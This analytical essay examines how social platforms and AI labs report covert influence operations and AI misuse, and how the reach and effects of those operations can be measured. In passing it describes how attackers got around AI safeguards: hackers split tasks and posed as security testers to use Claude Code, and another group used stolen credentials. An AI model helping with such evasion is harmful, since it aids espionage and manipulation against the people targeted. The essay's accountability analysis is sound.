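A company's definitions do not explain everything it leaves out. In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of fake accounts that had promoted US interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Twitter and Meta had removed the accounts that summer and supplied the data for the study. Meta initially named only the United States as the country of origin, then in November reported links to "individuals associated with the US military".

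Both companies had known about such activity much earlier. The Washington Post reported in September 2022 that a Facebook executive had privately warned the Pentagon in 2020 that if Facebook could find the Pentagon's fake accounts, US adversaries could too. In December The Intercept published internal Twitter emails showing that in 2017 the company had given special protection to a list of US military accounts. Some of those accounts later concealed their connection to the military, and Twitter left many of them online for years.

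A private warning may have been a sensible way to stop the activity, but Facebook did not usually give Russia or Iran one. Meta did eventually publish the case, though the public had to wait longer for it than it usually did for Russian or Iranian operations. Meta had also named people associated with the French military in December 2020, so its reports did not exclude Western governments altogether.

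Facebook usually announces when it removes an influence network, but it never announced the removal of one in India. According to a 2023 Washington Post investigation, its staff traced the network, which praised the Indian army's conduct in Kashmir and attacked local journalists, to the army's Chinar Corps. Executives in New Delhi objected to removing it, partly because they feared antagonizing the government, and the dispute lasted about a year before Facebook took the network down. Twitter removed a similar network and gave the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published an analysis in 2022.

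Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020, described delays that had less to do with political pressure. She told The Guardian in 2021 that she had discovered hundreds of fake Pages boosting the president of Honduras and that Facebook took 11 months to remove them. Meta's list of its own disclosures includes a Honduran takedown announced in July 2019. She also described an Indian network that Facebook was about to remove until staff found a direct link to a member of parliament from the ruling party. She thought the company prioritized cases that affected the United States and Western Europe or might cause bad publicity. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities.

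These accounts come from a former employee, leaked emails and unnamed staff, so some details may reflect one side of an internal argument. But they concern different countries and reached the public through different journalists, and they all describe managers delaying the next step after investigators had found a network. Takedown announcements don't show such delays because they normally omit when someone first reported the network internally.

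### Unwanted publicity and missing warnings

Some operators want companies to expose them. In what researchers call perception hacking, an operation with little influence tries to convince people that its influence is widespread, and a company's warning can help it do so. The standard example is the Internet Research Agency's false boast before the 2018 US midterms that it controlled the vote. Reporting the boast spread it to more people.

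A company can reduce this risk by stating plainly how few people an operation reached. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with the Breakout Scale, but headlines often leave out a low rating. François and douek describe a regular cycle in which platforms announce a campaign, their research partners analyze it, and journalists write exciting stories about operations that hardly anyone saw.

Platforms have stopped notifying the people whom operations reached. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr notified some users who had interacted with Russian accounts, and Tumblr's emails identified the accounts. The companies had borrowed the idea from Google, which since 2012 had warned users when state-backed hackers targeted them. Google declined to do the same for propaganda, explaining to a US senator that it could not identify everyone who had watched a YouTube video without logging in.

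No platform has explained why it gave up the notices. One difficulty is that someone who liked a fake activist's post last year has no obvious next step, whereas someone warned about hacking can change a password. AI labs know even less about who reads an operation's output, but they sometimes know whom an operator has targeted. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to profile individuals inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. They also impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts. Anthropic's account describes bans but no warnings to the people profiled. A warning might be far more useful to them than to a casual reader, although contacting someone in Iran about an opposition group could endanger that person.

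### How platform reporting shrank

Facebook promised that its monthly reports would cover "all networks we take down" for coordinated inauthentic behavior. Outsiders could not verify this, but it meant that if a network was missing from the reports, Facebook either had not removed it or had removed it under a different label.

According to Meta's list, its last monthly report covered January 2022, and quarterly reports began that April. In December 2025 Meta moved to two reports a year, which it said would allow deeper analysis, and added sections on fraud and AI. Meta also said the new report covers only the trends and cases it considers notable, not all of its enforcement.

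Meta's switch to reporting a selection of notable cases matters more than the schedule. Two reports a year could still list every network, but Meta can now leave out an embarrassing one without breaking any commitment. The December 2025 report covers eight influence operations, and Meta may have removed only those eight in those six months or many more.

Other promises lapsed more quietly. In October 2020 Facebook published what it said was the first in a series of reports on "inauthentic behavior", the broader category that includes much of the gray area between spam and political manipulation. Meta's list, which runs to December 2024, contains no second report in the series.

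Twitter's archive ended in stages. The company added nothing between February and October 2021, although its investigators were still removing operations. It made its last public release that December, with data on 3,465 accounts. It then replaced the archive with the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which gave data only to researchers it had approved. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and by January 2023 Reuters was reporting that the consortium had stalled. Google's bulletin, which was the least informative format and took the least effort to maintain, outlasted the consortium. In the second quarter of 2025 it was still listing thousands of YouTube channels linked to China, in the same short entries as before.

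### How AI labs choose their cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the detailed case report, but neither has published anything like Twitter's archive or promised to cover every operation it finds. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Novel cases are useful to other investigators, who already know the older methods. But selecting for novelty would leave out further operations that use a familiar method, even if that method accounts for most of the abuse.

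The September report covers nine influence operations, none of which Anthropic traces to the United States. Anthropic's Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases were both domestic, so a lack of interest in domestic politics can't be the reason. It may not have found a US operation that was clearly deceptive, since a US campaign consultant's requests can look much like legitimate work. It may also have been wary of banning a US consultant, which would be more controversial than banning a Russian broadcaster. Readers can't tell which explanation is right. The labs do not seem to report only on US adversaries, though. Anthropic attributed one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, and OpenAI's first report on influence operations included a company in Israel.

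Labs have commercial interests as well as national ones, and those interests became an issue in June 2026.

### OpenAI's report on attacks against data centers

On June 10 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT users who probably came from China. The first, which it called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote comments and comic strips blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as ordinary Americans posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI judged that the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

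The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. Its users asked for images of President Trump and wanted no mention of Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not identify their employer, but it connected their X accounts to others that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI found almost no engagement with the activity and gave it the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale.

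The findings suited OpenAI because it needs data centers and opposition to them was growing. The report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership and compares the attacks on OpenAI to earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies that competed with Chinese ones.

OpenAI's report also appeared during a political argument over data centers. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that pro-AI groups were blaming China for hostile posts about data centers, while critics accused the industry of using China as a bogeyman. Republicans in Congress had just asked for an investigation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign*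 (2026) pointed out that the campaign had used accurate information.

Independent researchers had found little to support the larger theory that China was behind the opposition. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that he and his colleagues "haven't found much", in a story WNYC carried as *The theory taking the rich by storm*. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika had followed the subject on several platforms for a year without seeing evidence of an organized or large-scale effort.

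OpenAI did not endorse the larger theory. Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that the Chinese operators had tried to interfere in it, with no sign of success. This answers the charge that OpenAI exaggerated the campaign's effect. That the posts contained true claims is also a weak objection, because the operators deceived readers about who was making them.

It is harder to say why OpenAI devoted a whole report to these two groups. OpenAI argued that they showed which messages Chinese operators were testing against AI infrastructure, but it did not say how many other operations it had banned in the same period or what they were about. The report would look quite different if two of fifty banned operations mentioned AI than if two of three did. Readers also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have given equal prominence to a covert campaign in favor of data centers.

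An announcement from X in August shows how much such a figure can change a story. X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), and drew attention to 200 of them that had posted about AI and energy policy. Those 200 made the headline, although they were only one in a thousand of the accounts. Axios noted that X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centers for his AI businesses. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, and 200 obscure accounts could hardly explain opposition that widespread.

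### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic had faced a different complaint seven months earlier, after it published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, 2025. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations. The AI did most of the work, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

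The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other organizations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. Private sharing can protect the organizations that receive the indicators, but it doesn't help small companies outside the group or let the public test Anthropic's claims.

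Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked for more detail on how it had worked, including where the model had made things up, how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Such details would help defenders more than a general warning, and they are less sensitive than a victim's name.

The attribution was also hard to assess. A commentary in SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese operations. He also said the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The holiday is stronger evidence than the office hours, which much of East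 Asia shares. Anthropic could have included all of this in the report. Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent defender of open models, accused the company of trying to scare governments into regulating open-source AI out of existence, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Meta had an interest in that argument too. A motive like the one LeCun alleged gives readers a reason to want evidence from someone other than Anthropic, though it does not show that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the attack.

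Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. She reasoned that they could have used a private model but chose a US service that was likely to notice them, perhaps to send Washington a message. This would be perception hacking applied to espionage. Her explanation is possible, but the hackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be security testers, which suggests that they hoped to go unnoticed for as long as possible. They may have preferred Claude Code. The Chinese propagandists in OpenAI's cases also used ChatGPT although they had alternatives at home.

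Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses much more of Beaumont's complaint. It names the malware used by the group it links to Russian intelligence gathering. It lists domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts for the Malaysian operation. It also gives a sample of domains for the 70 invented news sites and the identifier that ties them to one operator, with the full list available separately. Investigators at other companies can search for these traces, and journalists can visit archived posts and judge the material.

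The lists of indicators are uneven, however. For the Bangladeshi operation, Anthropic gives script names and describes the output format. The Iranian list includes institutions and project code names, which help readers understand the operation but are of little use for blocking it. Even with better indicators, a reader who verified all nine influence cases still wouldn't know what Anthropic left out.

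### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published one study that looks beyond its most striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

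The result is very different from the case studies. In September's report, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations. Among the 832 accounts, the most common use was preparation, such as writing malware, with 69% of users seeking this kind of help. Only 54 users (6.5%) had AI help with lateral movement, which means spreading between computers inside a victim's network. Someone who read only the case studies would therefore overestimate how often AI runs an attack from beginning to end. But averages might obscure the few users who can do the most harm. The group in the November 2025 report used 30 techniques, similar to many medium-risk users, but received the highest possible risk score because of how it linked them together.

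Even this larger sample includes only accounts with enough detail for Guru and colleagues to classify, and they do not say how many others Anthropic banned. This selection could affect the rise they report in the share of users who scored as medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The sample had about 0.5 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first period (33.5/66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1/43.9). If the real mix of users stayed the same, a higher-risk account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, must have risen to about two and a half times what it was. That seems a large change for one year, but it is possible for a young team that was building new detection tools and concentrating on serious cases. The scores also depend partly on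 Anthropic's classifiers and on Claude's assessment of each user's skill.

Guru and colleagues also found that users were asking for more help inside victims' networks and less help with standalone malware. This could reflect a real change in behavior, but because the finding comes from the same accounts, it could also reflect a change in which accounts were selected. Publishing the number of bans in each period, and the number that lacked enough detail, would help readers judge between these explanations. A similar study of influence operations would be at least as useful, since outsiders know about them almost entirely through individual cases.

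### What other AI developers publish

Google has come closest to publishing an overview of state-backed misuse. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, describes country by country how groups Google was already tracking used its Gemini models. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the use by influence operations. The report shows which activities are common, but because it starts from known groups, it reveals little about new ones. It also includes few traces that outsiders could follow. Google's later reports on AI misuse focus more on malware and hacking, while its bulletin still covers influence operations on YouTube separately.

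Microsoft publishes research on state-backed groups and an annual security report, but no regular account of the users it bans from its AI services. It disclosed one case, unusually, through a lawsuit that became public in January 2025. The company accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI image service, and later named four alleged members. A lawsuit takes far more work than a blog post, and few influence operations would justify one. But it requires the company to put its evidence before a judge, and the accused can dispute that evidence.

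By late 2025, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese labs had not started a comparable series of public case reports. This doesn't show that their models attract less abuse. The Chinese police user in OpenAI's "cyber special operations" case, for example, described using DeepSeek and Qwen. The developers of those models cannot see what happens on copies that people run on their own computers, but they could report misuse of their own chatbots and paid services. The labs that look for misuse and publish what they find appear to have the biggest problem, as Facebook and Twitter once did.

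### Reasons to withhold

Privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy at a lab than at a platform. Twitter's archive was mostly public posts from fake accounts. A lab's evidence is private conversations, which may include an operator's health worries or a victim's stolen documents. The operator may also be a junior employee or a freelancer who did not know the client. If the lab has made a mistake, publishing the logs would expose an innocent person, and changing the name might not protect someone whose employer and projects appear in the text.

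An ongoing investigation can justify a delay in publishing. When Reddit first discussed Russian activity in 2018, it said it had not wanted to "tip our hand too much" while it was still investigating. A hacking victim may also need time to close a breach before it becomes public. This could account for some of the two months between Anthropic's discovery of the espionage campaign and its report. But an investigation can stay open indefinitely, so a company can always use one as an excuse not to publish.

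Companies also worry about teaching operators how to avoid detection. The Chinese operators who used OpenAI's models had studied Facebook's systems in detail and planned backup accounts, which suggests that operators would also study a description of a lab's classifiers. The danger depends on what the lab describes. Publishing the name of a fake website reveals little about how the lab found it. If the lab published the exact combination of prompts that triggered an alert, that signal could be useless within a day. Operators already know that they have lost their accounts, so they learn nothing new when a lab simply announces a takedown.

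None of these reasons applies to a simple count, and only rarely would one justify hiding for years that an operation existed.

### A rule that would limit selection

A lab could keep a public register with a short entry for every covert influence operation it has acted against. Each entry would give the number of accounts, the apparent countries of origin and target, the lab's confidence in any attribution, and the Breakout Scale rating. It would also state whether the lab found the operation itself or received a tip. The lab would have to publish the entry within six months of the first ban. It could still choose the most interesting cases for full reports, but readers would know how many operations it had chosen from.

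The rule should apply as soon as investigators identify a probable influence operation, whatever policy the lab later uses to ban the accounts. Otherwise a lab could remove an operation from the register by calling it spam, as platforms could. Each entry should also include the date staff first reported the operation internally, which would have revealed the 11-month delay in the Honduran case.

If the lab needs to withhold a detail, it should publish the rest of the entry and give the reason. For example, it might name a region instead of a country with very few users, or give a range instead of the exact number of accounts. Someone outside the communications and government relations teams should approve any delay beyond six months and review it regularly. If an operation concerns the lab itself, its competitors or a policy on which it lobbies, the full report should disclose that interest,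 and an independent researcher should examine the evidence before publication. OpenAI could have done this in June 2026 without dropping any of its findings.

Short entries would take little work to produce, which matters because many of the more ambitious formats have disappeared. They would also be less satisfying to an operator who wants attention, since each operation would get only one line among dozens.

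A lab could still cheat by omitting an entry, and only an auditor or regulator with access to its records could tell. Readers could not tell from the register whether a lab with a short list had few operations to find or hardly investigated, unless it also published how many investigators it employed and how many leads they had followed.

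## Measuring whether enforcement works

A public register would show how many operations a lab had acted against and how far the lab thought each had spread, but little about how many it had missed or whether any operation had changed what people believed or did. Account removals can rise because enforcement is improving or because operators are creating more accounts. Companies still often present removals as evidence of success, partly because they are easy to count.

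Suppose operators create 1,000 fake accounts in one quarter and a platform removes 900. In the next quarter they create 10,000 and the platform removes 9,500. Removals have risen more than tenfold and the share removed has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number of fake accounts still active has also risen, from 100 to 500. Users may be no worse off if nobody reads those 500, or much worse off if one of them has a large following.

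### What removal counts leave out

Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for that half-year. Removals rose by 59%, but there was no sign that fake accounts made up a smaller share of Facebook's daily users. Meta's estimate of that share went from about 4% to about 5%. The actual increase may have been small, since a rise from 4.4% to 4.6% would round to the same figures.

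The number of removals also depends on how attackers work. Facebook removed more than 3 billion fake accounts in the six months to March 2019. *Facebook pulls down over 3 billion fake accounts* reports that the company blamed the increase on automated attacks that create many accounts at once. If a script opens a million accounts and Facebook removes them all within minutes, the total rises by a million without any user being affected.

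These figures barely reflect influence operations. In the second half of 2025, Meta removed one coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network aimed at countries in the European Economic Area. That network could have been ten times as large without visibly changing a worldwide total of 1.8 billion fake accounts.

AI labs publish much smaller numbers, but these are no easier to interpret. OpenAI had reported "over 40 networks" by October 2025, or about two a month. That total combines influence operations with scams, hacking and authoritarian governments' use of AI to control their populations. It includes only networks that OpenAI chose to report, and one network may be a single account or dozens. A higher total could mean that OpenAI faced more abuse, hired more investigators or published more of the cases it found.

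A percentage can be just as hard to interpret. For example, nearly 92% of the prompts that Meta's classifier flagged for cyber misuse concerned exploit development, though one prompt can fall into several categories. Roughly 15% included requests for remote access trojans, which let an attacker control someone else's computer, and 1.3% concerned ransomware. Meta noted that requests for help with social engineering, such as phishing messages, were surprisingly rare, given how often real attacks begin that way.

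The classifier may simply be better at recognizing exploits than phishing. Suppose users make 1,000 requests for exploits and 1,000 for phishing messages. A request for exploit code is fairly distinctive, so the classifier flags 900 of them. A phishing message can look like any other business email, so it flags only 50 of those requests. About 95% of the flagged prompts would concern exploits, even though users asked for both equally often.

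Meta acknowledges that its observations depend on "where and how we look", but concludes that AI appears to be increasing the number of attackers by lowering the skill they need. One month of prompts is poor evidence for this. Meta would need to compare two periods and count people instead of prompts, because one person can send hundreds of prompts.

### Estimating what nobody found

For some kinds of harmful content, a platform can estimate what it missed by checking a random sample of what users see. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) calls these estimates prevalence. For adult nudity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence is much more informative than the number of pictures removed, but a new measuring method can also change it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company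 will use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports, so it should run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

Random sampling is a poor way to measure influence operations because they are rare and hard to recognize. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample includes a covert operator's post, a reviewer may not be able to tell it from any other opinion, whereas nudity can be identified from one picture. At an AI lab, sampling would also mean reading thousands of innocent people's conversations.

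Two companies could estimate how many influence operations exist by comparing their lists of the operations each has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose one company finds 40 operations and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first company found 12 of the second company's 30, or 40%. If that is also its success rate overall, its 40 operations are 40% of the total, which must be 100. In general, the estimate is

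N = (first company's total × second company's total) / number in common

which here is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The companies know of 58 different operations between them (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that neither company's discoveries affect the other's. Suppose instead that the second company spends much of its time following tips from the first. It still finds 30 operations, but now 24 of them are also on the first company's list. The estimate falls to 50:

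| Operations in common | Estimated total | Known to at least one company | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |

Companies often share tips, which makes their findings overlap more and can make it seem that they have found nearly every operation. Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI began investigating articles and social media posts about African politics after a lead from Meta. Companies would therefore have to record where each lead came from and compare only the operations they found independently. Even then, a tip may arrive just before a company would have found the operation by itself.

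Some operations are also easier to find than others, and this biases the estimate in the same direction. For example, there might be 50 careless operations and 100 careful ones. If the first company finds 70% of the careless operations, the second finds 50%, and each finds 5% of the careful ones, the companies again find 40 and 30, with about 18 in common, nearly all of them careless. The estimate would be about 67, less than half of the true total of 150.

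The estimate can also be too high. If one company mostly investigates Russian operations and the other mostly Chinese ones, their lists will have few operations in common, which inflates the estimate. An operation that uses only Claude also cannot appear on OpenAI's list, however good OpenAI's investigators are. Comparing two platforms that host the same kind of campaign would probably give a better estimate than comparing two labs.

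The estimate could also be well off by chance, because the numbers are so small. With 12 operations in common, a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total, even if every assumption holds. Such a rough estimate could still be useful. A company that believed it was catching nearly everything would have to explain why another company kept finding operations it had missed.

### How far an operation spread

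The most widely used measure of spread is the Breakout Scale. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), designed it for researchers who have just found an operation and do not know exactly what it was trying to achieve. They look at where the material has appeared and who has repeated it, and put the operation in one of six categories:

| Category | Definition | Recent cases that labs put there |
|---|---|---|
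| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan posts supporting the government |
| Two | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The French agency's 70 news sites; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Spreads in several communities on several platforms | The three Iranian institutions; the Bangladeshi fake news |
| Four | Leaves social media and gets amplification from mainstream media | The Central African radio operation |
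| Five | Gets amplification from celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people | – |
| Six | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | – |

The scale measures how material spread across communities and platforms, not how many people saw it. A post seen by a million people in one community on one platform belongs in Category One, while a post seen by a few dozen people in different communities on different platforms belongs in Category Three.

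In its February 2026 report, for example, OpenAI put one operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. OpenAI gave a lower rating, the top of Category Three, to "Fish Food", an operation linked to the Russian Rybar network. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one "Fish Food" post on X had over 150,000 views. "Fish Food" probably reached far more people, but OpenAI had not seen mainstream news outlets pick it up. Both ratings are consistent with Nimmo's definitions.

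Some of Anthropic's ratings are harder to reconcile with those definitions. The Malaysian operation used several platforms, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because there was no evidence that it had broken out into authentic communities. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it had no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By the standard Anthropic applied to the Malaysian operation, the Bangladeshi one should also have been in Category Two.

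The Category Four rating for the Central African case raises a different problem. The Wagner Group had created and funded the radio station that broadcast the material, and being broadcast by its own side's station does not show that an operation has broken out. Anthropic also says local news outlets carried the material, which supports the rating better if those outlets were independent. Anthropic gave no rating to the case of the four Claude users who supplied Russian state media. This was reasonable, since the outlets were both the operation and its means of reaching the public.

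A lab could avoid most of these inconsistencies by listing who repeated the material and whether the operation controlled or paid them. It should report view counts separately, if it has them.

The scale is least useful for operations that do not want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral but not ones that build relationships or join communities, and quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for new frameworks to evaluate the latter. In the case of the exiled Iranian opposition group, for example, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist so that they could impersonate him. They also analyzed roughly 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put this operation in Category Two, but in a country that jails dissidents, someone deceived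 by a friend's impersonator could come to much more harm than someone who sees a fake news story.

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the Breakout Scale with several alternatives and finds that they use different terms for what they measure, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) notes that the scale lets analysts assess an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behavior. This makes it practical, but also means a high rating isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded.

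### Views and operators' own figures

"Fish Food" was also close to an accidental experiment, because accounts of very different sizes posted text from the same batch of seven. Of the six posts that OpenAI found on X, the most popular had about 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. If views are proportional to followers, differences in wording, timing and luck account for only the remaining factor of about four.

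This suggests that a lab should not measure its success by how much text it stopped an operation from producing, although it was not a real experiment, because the posts differed and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. If OpenAI had banned the user a day earlier, it would have prevented seven posts, but nearly all the views on X came from the accounts with large followings. Those accounts also posted material that did not come from ChatGPT, so they could have continued without it.

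Operators keep their own statistics, and labs sometimes see them. The developer of the Malaysian platform, which Anthropic calls GTG-84005, used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views for each person the platform promoted or attacked. The dashboard for one senior government official recorded figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify because they came from the operation's own tools.

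The view count is also doubtful because users of the platform could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million on the Malaysian prime minister's account. A dashboard that counts views would include these artificial ones, so the figure might accurately describe what appeared on X without being evidence that any voter had watched anything. The company behind the platform also had a reason to display large numbers, because it wanted to sell the system. It advertised the system as "military-grade" and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

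The Chinese law enforcement user's status reports deserve similar caution. Among the memes OpenAI found on Pixiv from the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the most popular had 108 views, although platforms may have already removed others. The user's admission that platforms had taken down almost 200 accounts is more believable than the boasts, because it made the user's organization look bad.

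Scammers have a reason to keep accurate accounts because they want to know how much money they are making. The operators of the Indonesian dating scam had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim and estimated how much more money the scammers could extract. OpenAI could not confirm the income these reports suggested, and the employees who supplied the figures may have exaggerated to please their supervisors, but a bank or payment company could check the actual transfers. Influence operations have no equivalent record of how many people they have persuaded.

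### Whether anyone changed their mind

*On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) observes that the effects of an influence operation are hard to measure even with clear evidence that it took place. One difficulty is that researchers usually learn about an operation after it is over, when it is too late to ask people what they thought before it began.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, had the necessary data for the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked them afterward how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect everything posted over eight months by the accounts those people followed, about 1.2 billion posts. When Twitter later released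 its lists of accounts run by foreign operations, the researchers could work out which respondents had probably encountered those accounts.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans may have seen at least one IRA post on Twitter, but 1% of survey respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the typical respondent's feed contained none. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

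The researchers then tested whether people with more exposure had changed more between April and the election. They looked at eight policy issues, overall ideology, how far apart people thought the candidates were, and voting. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these.

Failing to find an effect does not prove there was none, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For all but one of 18 measures of political attitudes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists usually consider small. For voting, their best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

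Even the top of that range would probably not have decided the election. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.78-point shift would change the margin among Twitter users by about 1.6 points. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the overall margin would have moved by about a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed that state as well as Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the election.

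The study has important limits. The researchers could not assign exposure at random, so people who encountered IRA posts may have differed from others in ways that also affected their opinions. They knew which posts were available in someone's feed but not which ones the person read. They relied on Twitter's identification of the accounts, and Twitter did not explain its method in detail. About 15 respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of intense exposure.

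The study by Eady and colleagues also covers only one platform and leaves out other parts of the Russian effort, such as the theft and leak of Democratic emails. They suggest that the IRA may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which damaged trust in the election. A survey of who saw which posts would miss that effect, because people could get the idea from the news without seeing the posts.

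An experiment would be stronger evidence. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections that surveyed participants at two stages about their political views. Researchers can run such a study with people who post under their own names, but they could not ethically expose voters to a foreign government's covert propaganda during an election. They could instead randomly show some people a warning or correction about an operation the public had already encountered, and test whether it helped.

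Twitter did very little about the IRA during the campaign covered by the 2016 study, which may be the study's most important fact for people who run enforcement. If a campaign that ran almost unhindered for months had no detectable effect on votes, removing a similar campaign probably won't have one either. Companies therefore should not cite a takedown as proof that they protected an election. They still have good reasons to remove such accounts, including the harassment of individuals and the damage to public trust. A later operation may also be more persuasive, since it could use a language model to hold thousands of conversations at once, which the IRA could not do.

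### What AI added

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It considers whether AI made an operation faster, larger or deeper. This is the right comparison in principle, but Anthropic can see only what operators did with Claude and has to guess what they would have done without it.

One group of criminals, for example, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. To measure the uplift, Anthropic would need to know how long the same theft would take a skilled criminal with ordinary scripts. In another case, Anthropic can compare staffing before and after AI. A Chinese unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This suggests a large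 saving in labor. To show an increase in harm, Anthropic would also need to know how many investigations the old teams completed and what happened to the people they investigated.

Speed and scale can also be poor measures of harm. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm differ, and that a person directed every step in several of its most serious hacking cases. Claude helped the French agency publish thousands of articles on its news sites, which would otherwise have taken a large newsroom, but few people seem to have read them, so Claude may have added almost nothing to the agency's influence.

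To find out whether a ban works, a lab needs to compare what the operation can do with the lab's model to what it can do after the ban. Suppose an operator can write 10 convincing articles a day by hand, 90 with an open-weight model and 100 with Claude. Claude adds 90 articles a day compared with using no AI, but banning the operator from Claude prevents only 10, because the operator can switch to the open-weight model. The campaign against Japan's prime minister, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, suggests that a ban sometimes prevents very little.

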